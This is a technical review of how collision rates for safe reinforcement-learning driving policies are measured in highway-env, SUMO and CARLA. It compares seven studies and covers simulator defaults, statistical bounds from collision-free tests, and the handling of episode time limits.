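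Several other tasks contained a fault for years. highway-env builds its merges, roundabouts and junctions from separate lane segments joined end to end. The Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* explains that, before version 1.12, a car's search for its neighbours stopped at the end of its own segment, so it could not detect a vehicle just past the boundary, even one directly ahead. The list of affected tasks does not include highway-v0. The developers corrected the fault in new versions such as merge-v1 and intersection-v2, but left the old behaviour in merge-v0 and the other original tasks so that researchers could still reproduce earlier results. Two papers can therefore report a collision rate for "the highway-env merge task" even though the background cars in one of them could not detect some of the vehicles around them.

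The most visible problem is in the junction task. On the Farama Foundation's *Intersection* page, the original developer warns that background cars sometimes collide with one another and block the road. He considered this acceptable because it was rare and because the ego vehicle could wait for the episode to end after 13 seconds, though an episode that ends this way still counts as collision-free.

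### SUMO's drivers choose a safe speed

SUMO's default driver comes from work by Stefan Krauß in the 1990s. IDM balances progress against the gap ahead, whereas the Krauss model calculates the highest speed at which the car could still stop in time if the car in front began to brake now. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, write the condition as

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \le \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

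On the left is the distance the follower needs to stop from speed *v*: its braking distance at deceleration *b*, plus the distance it covers during a time allowance *τ*. On the right is the leader's braking distance from speed *V* at deceleration *B*, plus the gap *g* between the cars. If both cars brake equally well, the highest speed that meets the condition is

$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{(b\tau)^2 + V^2 + 2bg}$$

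At each step, the car takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the speed it can reach by accelerating as hard as it can, and its maximum speed. SUMO then subtracts a random amount to represent an imperfect driver. The level of imperfection is set on a scale from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.5. Because the random amount can only make the car slower, it produces drivers who dawdle, which is useful for studying traffic jams, but never drivers who misjudge a distance and follow too closely.

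Krauß proved that a car obeying this kind of rule does not hit the car ahead, provided that the simulation step is no longer than *τ*, the follower brakes no harder than the leader, and the cars start in a safe state. Erdmann and Wagner explain that the braking condition is needed because the formula uses only the positions where the two cars come to rest. A follower with stronger brakes can approach so fast that it passes through the leader's position while both are still braking, even though its calculated stopping point is safely behind the leader's. SUMO avoids this by assuming, when it calculates the follower's speed, that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower.

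The condition about the starting state matters most for tests of a learned policy, because a lane change can create an unsafe state in a single step. In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when it moves in 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 24. SUMO's defaults are a *τ* of one second, ordinary braking of 4.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 2.5 metres, which it subtracts from the real gap before calculating the safe speed. The safe speed is then about 16.5 metres per second, but ordinary braking can slow the follower only to 19.5 in the next one-second step.

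The cars still do not crash. With its default method, SUMO moves each car at its new speed for the whole step, as if it had slowed instantly at the start. The follower covers 19.5 metres while the ego vehicle covers 20, so the gap grows to 5.5 metres. A real car braking steadily over that second would have covered 21.75 metres, reducing the gap to 3.25 metres.

The step length also sets the reaction time, since each driver responds to the traffic as it was one step earlier. The default is one second, which is fairly close to a human reaction time. A researcher who shortens the step to a tenth of a second, perhaps to give the policy finer control, also shortens every other driver's reaction time to match. SUMO's *Safety* page describes a separate setting, the action step length, that restores the slower reactions.

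Erdmann and Wagner acknowledge that a model in which cars cannot crash makes crashes hard to study. SUMO can add perception errors or make drivers misjudge how hard the car ahead can brake, but Erdmann and Wagner write that turning these features into a proper model of traffic safety would take considerable work. Perception errors are particularly hard to set realistically because researchers can observe how a driver reacted but not what the driver misperceived.

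### What SUMO records as a collision

By default, SUMO registers a collision whenever the gap between two vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below the follower's minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres, even if the vehicles never touch. A policy that stops 2 metres behind a queue, as many human drivers do, is counted as having collided. The developers chose this rule to catch faults in the Krauss car-following model, which should never let the gap get that small. Setting the option `--collision.mingap-factor` to 0 limits the count to physical contact. Other car-following models in SUMO, including IDM, may not maintain the minimum gap, so changing the model can change the collision count even if no vehicles touch.

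At junctions the default has the opposite effect, because SUMO checks for collisions between vehicles inside a junction only if the user turns on `--collision.check-junctions`. At junctions of the type "unregulated", it never registers them. With the option off, the ego vehicle can drive through the side of a crossing car without SUMO recording a collision, so the collision rate in a study of unprotected left turns may be meaningless.

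By default, SUMO "teleports" the rear vehicle after a collision, taking it off the road and putting it back further along its route. If the ego vehicle ran into the car ahead, it reappears beyond the accident, and an evaluation script that checks only whether it arrived could record a success. Users can instead set SUMO to issue a warning, remove both vehicles or do nothing. Collisions with pedestrians produce only a warning unless the user changes a separate option.

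Counting teleports is an unreliable substitute for counting collisions. According to SUMO's documentation, the program also teleports vehicles that have been stuck in a traffic jam for too long, by default 300 seconds. A policy that blocks a junction could raise the teleport count without causing a collision.

### Built-in checks on the ego vehicle

A learning program usually controls its car in SUMO by sending a speed or a lane change through the TraCI interface. But SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* states that, by default, the car may drive slower than the speed it receives if the safety rules of its car-following model require it.

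The speedMode setting controls this. Its default value, 31, turns on five checks: the car may not exceed the safe speed, accelerate too hard or brake too hard, and it must respect right of way at junctions and brake for red lights. A second setting, laneChangeMode, applies similar checks to lane changes. By default, SUMO carries out a requested change only when the gaps to the cars in the new lane are safe, and it may adjust speeds to make room. The 5-metre cut-in above would not normally happen unless the researcher had relaxed this setting.

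In effect, the defaults put a shield around the policy. An untrained policy might order 30 metres per second at every step, whatever is in front of it. With the default speedMode, its car would still slow down behind a queue, stop at red lights, give way at junctions and finish the episode without a collision, so the policy would appear safe in the results although it had learned nothing. SUMO's advice for causing crashes on purpose through TraCI is to override the safe speed or force an unsafe lane change, which requires first disabling the checks in speedMode and laneChangeMode.

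SUMO also keeps little record of these checks. In *SUMO speed mode safety check result at intersections*, a message to the project's mailing list, a user asks how to find out when a vehicle has tried to break the right-of-way rule, reasoning that SUMO must be checking for this internally. A researcher can partly answer this by logging both the speed the policy ordered and the speed the car drove. The share of steps on which the two differ shows how often SUMO changed the policy's speed.

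Leaving the checks on is legitimate, because a real automated car may well have an emergency braking system underneath its learned policy, and it is useful to test the two together. But the collision rate then reflects both the policy and the checks, and a comparison between two policies is misleading if only one ran with the checks on. Some commands bypass the checks altogether. For example, TraCI's `moveTo` puts a vehicle at a chosen position without any collision check.

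### CARLA's traffic and its collision sensor

CARLA's background cars normally run under its Traffic Manager, a program that steers each one along a path on the map without any learning. At every step it checks for obstacles on the path, checks the traffic lights, chooses a speed and converts that into throttle, brake and steering. Researchers can easily make the traffic more dangerous by setting some cars to ignore lights, pedestrians or other vehicles for a chosen percentage of the time.

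To find obstacles, the program compares the space that vehicles and pedestrians occupy or are about to occupy. CARLA's *CollisionStage 8cpp source* extends the box around each pedestrian in the direction they are facing, by their current speed multiplied by a fixed time. A background car can therefore brake for someone who is about to step in front of it, but the prediction assumes that the person will keep going the same way. The program takes each pedestrian's speed, heading and size directly from the simulation, so a background car never fails to notice someone in the dark or behind a parked van. Testing an ego vehicle among such cars therefore doesn't show how it would respond to drivers who overlook pedestrians.

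Braking is more realistic in CARLA than in the other two simulators. A game engine's physics turns the brake command into motion, so a following vehicle cannot change speed instantly, and whether it stops in time also depends on its weight and simulated tyres. This makes the result of a cut-in harder to calculate by hand, and the result may change from one version of CARLA to the next.

CARLA usually detects crashes with a collision sensor that the researcher attaches to the ego vehicle. The sensor reports physical contact with anything, including vehicles, pedestrians, walls and street furniture, along with the force of the impact, and does not use a 2.5-metre margin. One accident can set off the sensor several times, for example when a car scrapes along a barrier, so the researcher has to decide when repeated contacts count as one collision and whether a light touch counts. The researcher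 also decides whether a collision ends the episode, which it did not in the original CARLA tests.

Many policies also receive *privileged state*, meaning exact information from the simulator that a real car would have to estimate. Yan and colleagues' merging policy received it, and policies in highway-v0 receive it by default. A policy that drives from CARLA's camera images must first detect the other cars. If it crashes more often than a policy with privileged state, the difference may come entirely from its vision rather than its driving decisions.

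### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a collision rate only if the paper gives the settings behind it as well as the simulator's name.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Simulator version and exact task name | merge-v0 and merge-v1 have different traffic |
| Background driver model, its parameters and its braking limit | Strong brakes behind the ego vehicle hide bad cut-ins |
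| How often background cars and the policy make decisions | This sets the other drivers' reaction time |
| Number, speed and starting positions of other cars | In highway-v0, a slow ego vehicle meets few of the 50 |
| speedMode, laneChangeMode or any other shield, and how often it intervened | The checks may have done the safe driving |
| What counts as a collision, including inside junctions | SUMO's defaults count some near misses and omit some crashes |
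| What happens after a collision | The ego vehicle may reappear further on and finish |
| What the policy observes | Exact positions remove all errors of perception |
| Average speed, task completion and episode length | A car can avoid crashes by hardly taking part |

A paper should also report how many times another vehicle rear-ended the ego vehicle. highway-env ends the episode after a crash, whichever car was at fault. Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark does the same, although its separate collision indicator counts only crashes that the ego vehicle caused. In the cut-in with a one-second delay, the follower rear-ends the ego vehicle, so always assigning fault to the rear car would wrongly excuse the policy that caused the crash.

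## What published safe reinforcement learning studies report

In the seven studies reviewed here, a car learns to avoid crashes through penalties, cost limits or estimates of risk. Some studies also check each action before the car carries it out.

The seven studies were chosen as illustrations rather than at random, so they can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The three from 2019 to 2024 all use SUMO and offer useful comparisons: a learned driver with SUMO's own driver, one method in two simulators, and a policy with and without a cost limit. The four from 2026 came from searches for recent preprints on safe reinforcement learning that name one of the simulators.

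### A learned driver against SUMO's own

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a policy on a straight three-lane motorway in SUMO, among other cars, some with a higher desired speed than the ego vehicle and some with a lower one. The reward penalised collisions, short gaps and any departure from the ego vehicle's desired speed. Once a second, the policy chose to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers switched off SUMO's safety mechanisms for the ego vehicle only, so SUMO did not shield the policy.

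The policy controlled the car in 100 one-minute scenarios in each of four conditions, and SUMO's default driver then controlled it in a repeat of the test. The policy crashed in 2%, 3%, 2% and 4% of the scenarios, while SUMO's driver never crashed. The policy was between 2% and 12% faster and changed lanes more often. Its 11 crashes in 400 minutes come to roughly one every 36 minutes, or one every 44 kilometres.

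The comparison was uneven because SUMO's default driver follows a rule meant to make rear-end collisions impossible, and its ordinary braking is 4.5 m/s², whereas the policy could brake at no more than 2 m/s². Some of the policy's crashes may also have been near misses, because the researchers counted any gap below a minimum safe distance as a collision in the reward. Still, SUMO's driver was the safer of the two. Makantasis and colleagues called the policy's collision rate "prohibitive" for real-world use and said the policy needed a separate safety mechanism.

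*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), a longer paper on the same experiments, adds a few hand-written rules to the policy. Under these rules, the car brakes if it is closing too fast on the car ahead and never moves in front of a faster one. With the rules on, the policy had no collisions in the same four conditions and lost less than 1% of its speed. It also had no collisions when the researchers added lorries, buses and motorcycles, simulated rain, or introduced errors of up to 10% in the measured distances to other cars. Because the learned policy crashed without the rules, these results show the safety of the two combined, not of the policy alone.

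### Seven studies side by side

In *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a car to turn left, turn right and go straight at a junction without traffic lights, first in SUMO and then in CARLA.

*Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost limit on a two-lane road in SUMO. The cost rises by 1 for every tenth of a second in which, at current speeds, the ego vehicle would hit the car ahead or be hit by the car behind in less than 2.7 seconds. An adjustable penalty pushes the total cost towards zero.

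In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) changed the driving conditions in highway-env from one episode to the next. The method infers the current conditions from the first moments of an episode, forecasts how they will change and predicts how much room the car will have. A filter then rejects manoeuvres that would leave too little room.

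Two of the papers test the same method in MetaDrive. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) combined a cost limit with CLIP, an existing model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. During training, the car earned a bonus when the picture of the scene matched descriptions of safe driving. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) tested the method again and reached different conclusions. The last study in the sample, by Yan and colleagues, tested merging in CARLA.

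In the table, a dash marks a figure that the researchers do not give when they describe their tests.

| Study | Scenario and background traffic | Horizon | Test episodes; training seeds | Compared with | Result | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makantasis and colleagues | SUMO, three-lane motorway, slow and fast cars | 60 s | 100 per condition; seeds – | SUMO's default driver | Crashes in 2–4%, against 0% | Cannot guarantee a collision-free path |
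| Liu and colleagues | SUMO and CARLA, junction without lights; CARLA cars ignore the ego vehicle | – | SUMO: 1,000; seeds –. CARLA: episodes –; 5 seeds | Earlier learned driver, IDM, random actions | Left turns completed: 98.3% in SUMO, 89.6% in CARLA | "can improve safety" |
| Xu and colleagues | SUMO, two-lane road, 15 IDM cars per km | About 75 s | 400 per traffic density; seeds – | Same learner without the cost limit | Crashes in 0%, against 1% | "superior safety" in simulation |
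| Yan and colleagues | CARLA, joining a motorway | 40 s | Ten runs of 100 episodes | Other learning methods | Crashes in 0%, or 4.6% when neighbours force lane changes | No claim of road safety |
| Tomashevskiy | highway-env merge-v0, conditions change between episodes | – | Episodes –; 3 seeds | Same learners without the filter | Collision rate 0.1–1.0%, against 5–19% | "substantially reduces collisions" |
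| Tetteh and Fleming, June | MetaDrive Medium | 1,000 steps | 100; 5 seeds | Cost limit without CLIP | "Catastrophes" in 26%, against 41% | "generalises to held-out MetaDrive Medium" |
| Tetteh and Fleming, September | MetaDrive Easy, Medium and Hard | 1,000 steps | 150, 250 and 500; 3, 5 and 10 seeds | Cost limit without CLIP | Hard: 19.4%, against 31.6%. Easy: 32.7%, against 14.0% | "conditional reduction in observed catastrophe rate" |

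The results column mixes several measures. Liu and colleagues report only how often the car completed its turn, so a failure may be a crash or a timeout. Tetteh and Fleming count an episode as a catastrophe when its total cost exceeds 100, four times their limit of 25, so a car could hit something in every episode without any of them counting as a catastrophe.

Tomashevskiy's rates are hard to interpret for another reason. With the filter on, the standard deviation across the three seeds never exceeds 0.01 percentage points. If the rate means crashes per episode, chance alone would normally produce larger differences between seeds unless each policy was tested on hundreds of thousands of episodes. It is unclear from the description of the experiments whether the tests were that large or the rate measures something else.

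### One method in SUMO and CARLA

Liu and colleagues added two components to a standard learning algorithm. An attention module weighs which of the nearby cars matter most. A safety layer corrects the chosen action when a crash looks close. It uses a danger signal *c*, which rises as the time to a collision falls, and a network *f* that predicts how the action *a* will change that signal over the next step:

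$$c(s') \approx c(s) + f(s)^{\top} a$$

If the predicted value exceeds the limit *C*, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to the limit:

$$a^* = \pi(s) - \left[\frac{f(s)^{\top}\pi(s) + c(s) - C}{f(s)^{\top} f(s)}\right]^{+} f(s)$$

The bracketed term is zero when the policy's action *π(s)* already meets the limit. The prediction is a learned linear approximation, so the correction can be wrong. The correction also comes very late. In Liu and colleagues' SUMO settings, the limit corresponds to a collision about 0.12 seconds away, whereas Xu and colleagues began counting a cost at 2.7 seconds.

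The researchers retrained the car from scratch in CARLA, so their results show whether the same design helps in both simulators, but not whether a policy trained in one works in the other. The table gives the percentage of left turns completed by cars trained only for that task.

| Version | SUMO | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 92.4 | 88.6 |
| With safety layer | 93.9 | 89.1 |
| With attention module | 94.5 | 81.8 |
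| With both | 98.3 | 89.6 |

The full method came first in both simulators, but its lead over the plain learner shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 1.0. Added alone, the attention module helped more than the other addition in SUMO but worsened results in CARLA. The other cars in SUMO used IDM and, as Liu and colleagues note, usually gave way to a car going straight or turning right, while the researchers set every other car in CARLA to ignore the ego vehicle. Either the simulator or this difference in traffic could have changed the order of the methods.

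### Tests drawn from the training scenarios

Xu and colleagues tested their policy with and without a cost limit on its training road, first at the same traffic density as in training and then at two others. Neither version crashed at 10 cars per kilometre. At 18, the version with the cost limit crashed in 0.75% of episodes and the version without it in 2.5%. Makantasis and colleagues also found more crashes in denser traffic, using a simpler simulator of their own in which the other cars kept a constant speed. Their policy had no crashes in 100 scenarios at the training density and two when they doubled the density.

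Researchers can also test on training scenarios by accident. In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported that their method cut catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium from 41% to 26% in scenarios held out from training. They had noticed that MetaDrive could reuse training scenarios without warning, and wrote that they had prevented this by enlarging the scenario pool from 100 to 10,000. But MetaDrive divides the requested scenario number by the pool size and uses the remainder. Their test scenarios began at number 10,000, which becomes number 0 with either pool size, so the larger pool did not prevent the reuse.

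The September paper by Tetteh and Fleming explains the mistake and describes all the MetaDrive results as tests within the training pool. The earlier tests had used the pool of 100, along with random traffic and a simulator that carried over some of its state from one episode to the next. With those problems fixed and new policies trained, the improvement on Medium disappeared (28.0% with the method, 26.0% without), while one appeared on Hard, where the June paper had reported a failure. Too many things changed between the two evaluations to tell which changes mattered.

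Tomashevskiy tested on road layouts held out from training, and the filter reduced collisions on all of them. The summary table probably contains an error. It puts the collision rate with the filter on at 0.34% for the unfamiliar motorway and 1.88% for the merge used in training, but the paper's detailed merge results average 0.34%. If the table has the two rows swapped, the rate was more than five times as high on the unfamiliar motorway as on the merge.

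### Changed settings

The SUMO studies cannot be ranked because each team changed different settings. Makantasis and colleagues stopped the other cars from making cooperative lane changes, so the ego vehicle had to get past them without their help. Xu and colleagues used different car-following and lane-changing models, capped the other cars at 60 km/h and let the ego vehicle brake at 9.8 m/s², nearly five times as hard as the 2019 policy could. The stronger braking alone could explain the difference between the reported 0% and 2–4%, so that difference may not be due to the newer algorithm.

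Xu and colleagues also don't say which of SUMO's built-in checks they left on for the ego vehicle. Their unconstrained policy crashed while changing lanes and while following another car, so some checks must have been off. In highway-env, the neighbour-detection fault in merge-v0 may have added to the crashes of Tomashevskiy's unfiltered policies.

Many of these changes are sensible because they help a reader judge an individual study, but they also make studies harder to compare. Switching off the checks made the 2019 results more informative, and Liu and colleagues' unresponsive traffic in CARLA was a harder test than the default traffic.

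### Easy opponents

Liu and colleagues used IDM as their rule-based baseline, and it completed only 73.4% of left turns in SUMO. The IDM formula doesn't make a driver wait for a gap in crossing traffic, and the IDM car finished its turn in about half the time the learned one took. Outperforming IDM on left turns is therefore weak evidence that the learned car drives well. The right turn was too easy, since a car choosing its actions at random completed 91.2% of them.

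More often, studies in the sample include no rule-based driver. Xu and colleagues compared their policy only with their own learner without the cost limit, although SUMO's default driver was available in the same program and had a perfect record in the 2019 tests. The two versions also differed in their penalties. The unconstrained version received a penalty of 200 points after each crash, while the constrained version had no crash penalty and learned from the near-miss cost instead. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the near-miss cost, which applies before a crash happens, and owe little to the limit.

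A learned baseline can be weak too. Tetteh and Fleming also tested their method on FormulaOne, a simulated, barrier-lined race track in the robot suite Safety-Gymnasium, and they point out that the choice of baseline reverses the result there. On the hardest level, their method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. The rate for the standard cost-limit method was 18.3% in one version and 2.5% in another, whose training settings matched Tetteh and Fleming's more closely.

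### Cars that avoid crashes by hardly moving

Only the MetaDrive and race-track results give clear signs that inactivity lowered the cost. On MetaDrive Hard, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP bonus had zero cost but a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without the bonus. Tetteh and Fleming say that less active policies may explain part of the fall in catastrophes.

The race track is a more extreme case. In June, Tetteh and Fleming presented their method as the only one that kept a substantial return, about 32 on the hardest level, while mostly staying within the cost limit. That return included a bonus for safe-looking pictures. When they removed the bonus in September, the return in testing fell to 0.06. None of the policies had reached even the first of the track's seven goals in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled (a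 correlation of 0.98), so a low cost mostly meant the car had not gone far.

Slow driving explains the other results less easily. Xu and colleagues' safer policy was also slightly faster, at 14.4 metres per second compared with 14.0. Tomashevskiy's filter usually raised the reward as well as preventing collisions. In Liu and colleagues' success rate, a stalled car would count as a failure.

### Ranking methods cheaply

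Defenders of these tests can reply that the tests are meant to compare methods, not to predict crashes on real roads. Delavari and colleagues describe CARLA as a safe, controlled and scalable place to compare and refine policies before deployment, and they value its ability to record and replay an experiment. On this view, simulated tests are a cheap and repeatable way to find the better method, and they can rule out a poor one without the expense of a vehicle trial.

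Simulator tests take little computing. Xu and colleagues trained each policy in about five hours on a desktop computer. The tests can also be repeatable. Once Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for every episode, repeated episodes gave identical results.

A ranking of methods should also hold when the methods are retrained, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Tetteh and Fleming trained the same method twice on MetaDrive, the catastrophe rates of the two sets of policies differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points. On Hard, the gap was 11.5 points for the seeds that both sets shared, nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement they attribute to the method. A team that trains each method only once cannot measure this variation. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a new method with two cost-limit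 methods, using a single random seed for all its learned models. Rankings can also change between simulators, as the order of Liu and colleagues' components did between SUMO and CARLA.

None of the seven studies presents its policy as ready for public roads, and some claim only what they measured. Makantasis and colleagues write in their longer paper that the method is "not yet ready for real-world adoption". Tetteh and Fleming's September abstract claims a reduction in one setting and no longer claims an ability to foresee collisions, which was the central claim in June. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to simulation and add in their conclusion that it assumes no modelling errors. Their abstract, however, reports the 0% collision rate but not the 0.75% rate in denser traffic.

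Other studies claim more than a ranking. Tomashevskiy describes collisions in driving simulations in the abstract, but in the conclusion extends the benefit to reinforcement learning systems "operating in changing environments" in general. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that they added the safety layer "to guarantee safe negotiation", and they conclude that the CARLA experiments proved it could effectively prevent collisions. In those experiments, adding the layer to the plain learner raised its success rate on left turns from 88.6% to 89.1%, and even the full method failed on about one left turn in ten.

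Abstracts outside the sample show the same range. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims only that its method avoids collisions better than other algorithms in simulation. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) reports a collision rate at least 22.66% lower than that of competing methods and lists "safety guarantee" among its keywords. The abstract does not give the collision rate, but a reduction of that size would lower a 10% rate to about 7.7%.

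## What short, collision-free runs can show statistically

A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a collision. A collision-free test therefore sets an upper limit on the collision rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on how many episodes the researchers ran.

### Three divided by the number of episodes

Suppose that every episode carries the same collision probability *p* and that the episodes are independent of one another. The chance of *n* episodes without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

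$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is 2.95% for 100 collision-free episodes and 0.3% for 1,000, the number Yan and colleagues ran in ordinary traffic. If the true collision rate were above the limit, a collision-free result would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the policy's true rate is below the limit.

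An episode of 40 seconds at 25 metres per second covers one kilometre, so 100 episodes cover 100 km. If none of them has a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about 3% per episode, or 3 collisions per 100 km. Showing a rate below one collision per million kilometres would take about 3 million collision-free kilometres. One collision would raise the required distance to about 4.7 million kilometres, and two would raise it to about 6.3 million.

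Simulators can cover such distances. The Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* trains a policy on a laptop at 14 decisions a second. At that rate, with one decision per second of driving, 3 million kilometres would take about 100 days, or one day on a hundred such laptops. The studies in the previous section ran far fewer episodes than that distance would require.

The rule also fails if the episodes are not independent. If a simulator gives identical results whenever a scenario is repeated, running 100 scenarios ten times each provides only 100 episodes of evidence.

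Small counts also weaken comparisons between methods. At the training density, Xu and colleagues compared two versions and found crash rates of 0% and 1%, or zero and four crashes in 400 episodes each. If both versions had the same true crash rate, one in eight comparisons with four crashes in total would have all four in the same version.

### How often people crash

Human drivers have on the order of one collision per million kilometres, but the figure varies with the roads, the severity of the crash and the rules for reporting it. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates a US rate of 2.1 crashes per million miles by dividing about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year by 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes benchmarks for human drivers on the kinds of street it serves in five US areas, excluding motorways. The federal road safety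 agency NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on all US roads in 2025. Its projection for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99.

The table converts these rates to kilometres and applies the 3/*n* rule to them.

| Event | Roads | What the rate counts | Human rate per million km | Clean kilometres needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
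| Any police-reported crash | All US roads | Crashes reported to police | 1.3 | 2.3 million |
| Crash with any injury | City streets, no motorways | Vehicles in police-reported crashes, plus an allowance for unreported ones | 2.4 | 1.2 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | City streets, no motorways | Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 1.0 | 2.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | City streets, no motorways | Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 0.14 | 21 million |
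| Death | All US roads | People killed, 2025 estimate | 0.0068 | 440 million |

The injury rate in the second row is higher than the first row's rate for all police-reported crashes, even though only some crashes cause injuries. This is because Waymo's benchmark covers busy city streets and counts each vehicle involved, while the national figure counts a two-car crash once. A simulated collision rate counts every crash involving the ego vehicle, so the per-vehicle figures are the closer match. None of these rates covers only motorways, the type of road that highway-v0 simulates.

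Reporting rules matter as much as road type. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) explains that US drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, depending on the state. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A simulator usually counts even the lightest touch as a collision, and SUMO by default also counts some near misses. Comparing its count directly with police data therefore makes the policy look worse than it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own comparison, because its database of incidents with automated cars includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report.

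Such corrections might change a comparison by a factor of two or three, but the shortage of test driving is a much bigger problem. After 100 collision-free episodes, the upper limit on the collision rate is 30,000 per million kilometres, about 23,000 times the national police-reported rate. The policy may be far safer than that, but the test is too short to show it.

### Driving to safety

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, did the same calculation for real cars. They wrote the confidence *C* gained from *n* miles without a failure as

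$$C = 1 - R^n$$

where *R* is the probability of completing a mile without one. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers did in 2013, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case. If the cars do cause deaths, at about the human rate, researchers have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The failure rates of safer cars are harder to estimate precisely because failures are rarer. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles could be enough for reported crashes and injuries, but concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

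A researcher in the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread objects that this treats mileage as the only thing known about the car. Engineers take many precautions before a car drives, so the researcher and colleagues ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence in the car.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault that causes a crash in 1% of episodes, and that without the fault the car never crashes. After 100 clean episodes, the chance of the fault falls to about 4%. This is more useful than "below 3% per episode", but it depends on the initial 10%, which the test can't provide. There may be little to base that figure on when the driver is a neural network that learned by trial and error. The same researcher still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing claims of great safety that rest on far too little evidence.

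### The error that more episodes leave alone

A simulated collision rate can differ from the rate on the road for two reasons:

$$p_{\text{road}} - \hat p = (p_{\text{road}} - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - \hat p)$$

Here *p̂* is the rate measured in the test, *p*<sub>sim</sub> is the rate that endless testing in the simulator would give, and *p*<sub>road</sub> is the rate on the road. The last bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of episodes *n* grows. The first bracket is the simulator's own error, which does not depend on *n*.

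The 5-metre cut-in described earlier causes no crash in highway-v0, however many times researchers test it, because the following car brakes without a human driver's delay. Running more episodes would make the estimated crash rate more precise, but it would still be wrong for human traffic.

The choice of traffic has the same effect within a single simulator. Yan and colleagues' 0.3% limit was correct for ordinary traffic, but their policy's collision rate was about fifteen times as high in traffic with forced lane changes.

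### Dangers that take longer than an episode

Ninety 40-second episodes add up to an hour of driving, but the simulation resets every 40 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second, 120 metres behind a car doing 22.5. It needs 48 seconds to catch up, so the episode ends before the policy has to respond to the car ahead. Similarly, if a mistake takes a minute to become dangerous, such as drifting into a group of cars with no way out, the episode ends before the danger appears.

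Converting a rate per episode into a rate per hour or per kilometre assumes that a collision is as likely in the first 40 seconds as it is later. Researchers can check this by running some much longer episodes and plotting when the collisions happen. If collisions become more frequent with time, the short test has underestimated the rate.

### When running out of time looks like a crash

The time limit can also distort the values that the policy learns. After a crash no further reward will come, so the value of what follows is zero. When the clock runs out, the road ahead still exists and the car could have kept earning reward. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the two cases as

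$$Q_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a true ending, such as a crash} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Code that uses the first line for both cases trains the policy as if reaching the time limit were as final as crashing. If the policy's inputs don't include the elapsed time, the training signal is then inconsistent, because the same stretch of open road is sometimes followed by more reward and sometimes by none.

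In an episode of 40 decisions, such a policy is trained roughly as if each decision had a 1-in-40 chance of ending all future reward. A discount factor of 0.99 then behaves like 0.99 × 0.975, or about 0.965, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 decisions to about 29. With a discount factor of 0.8, the horizon only shrinks from 5 decisions to about 4.5. Undervaluing the future also reduces the policy's incentive to avoid crashes, because the reward lost in a crash counts for less.

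The mistake was common. Older versions of Gym returned a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. Gym 0.26 and later versions return two signals. The Farama Foundation's code for highway-v0 now correctly marks a crash as a termination and the 40-second limit as a truncation. An algorithm can still ignore the distinction, so researchers should report how theirs treats time limits.

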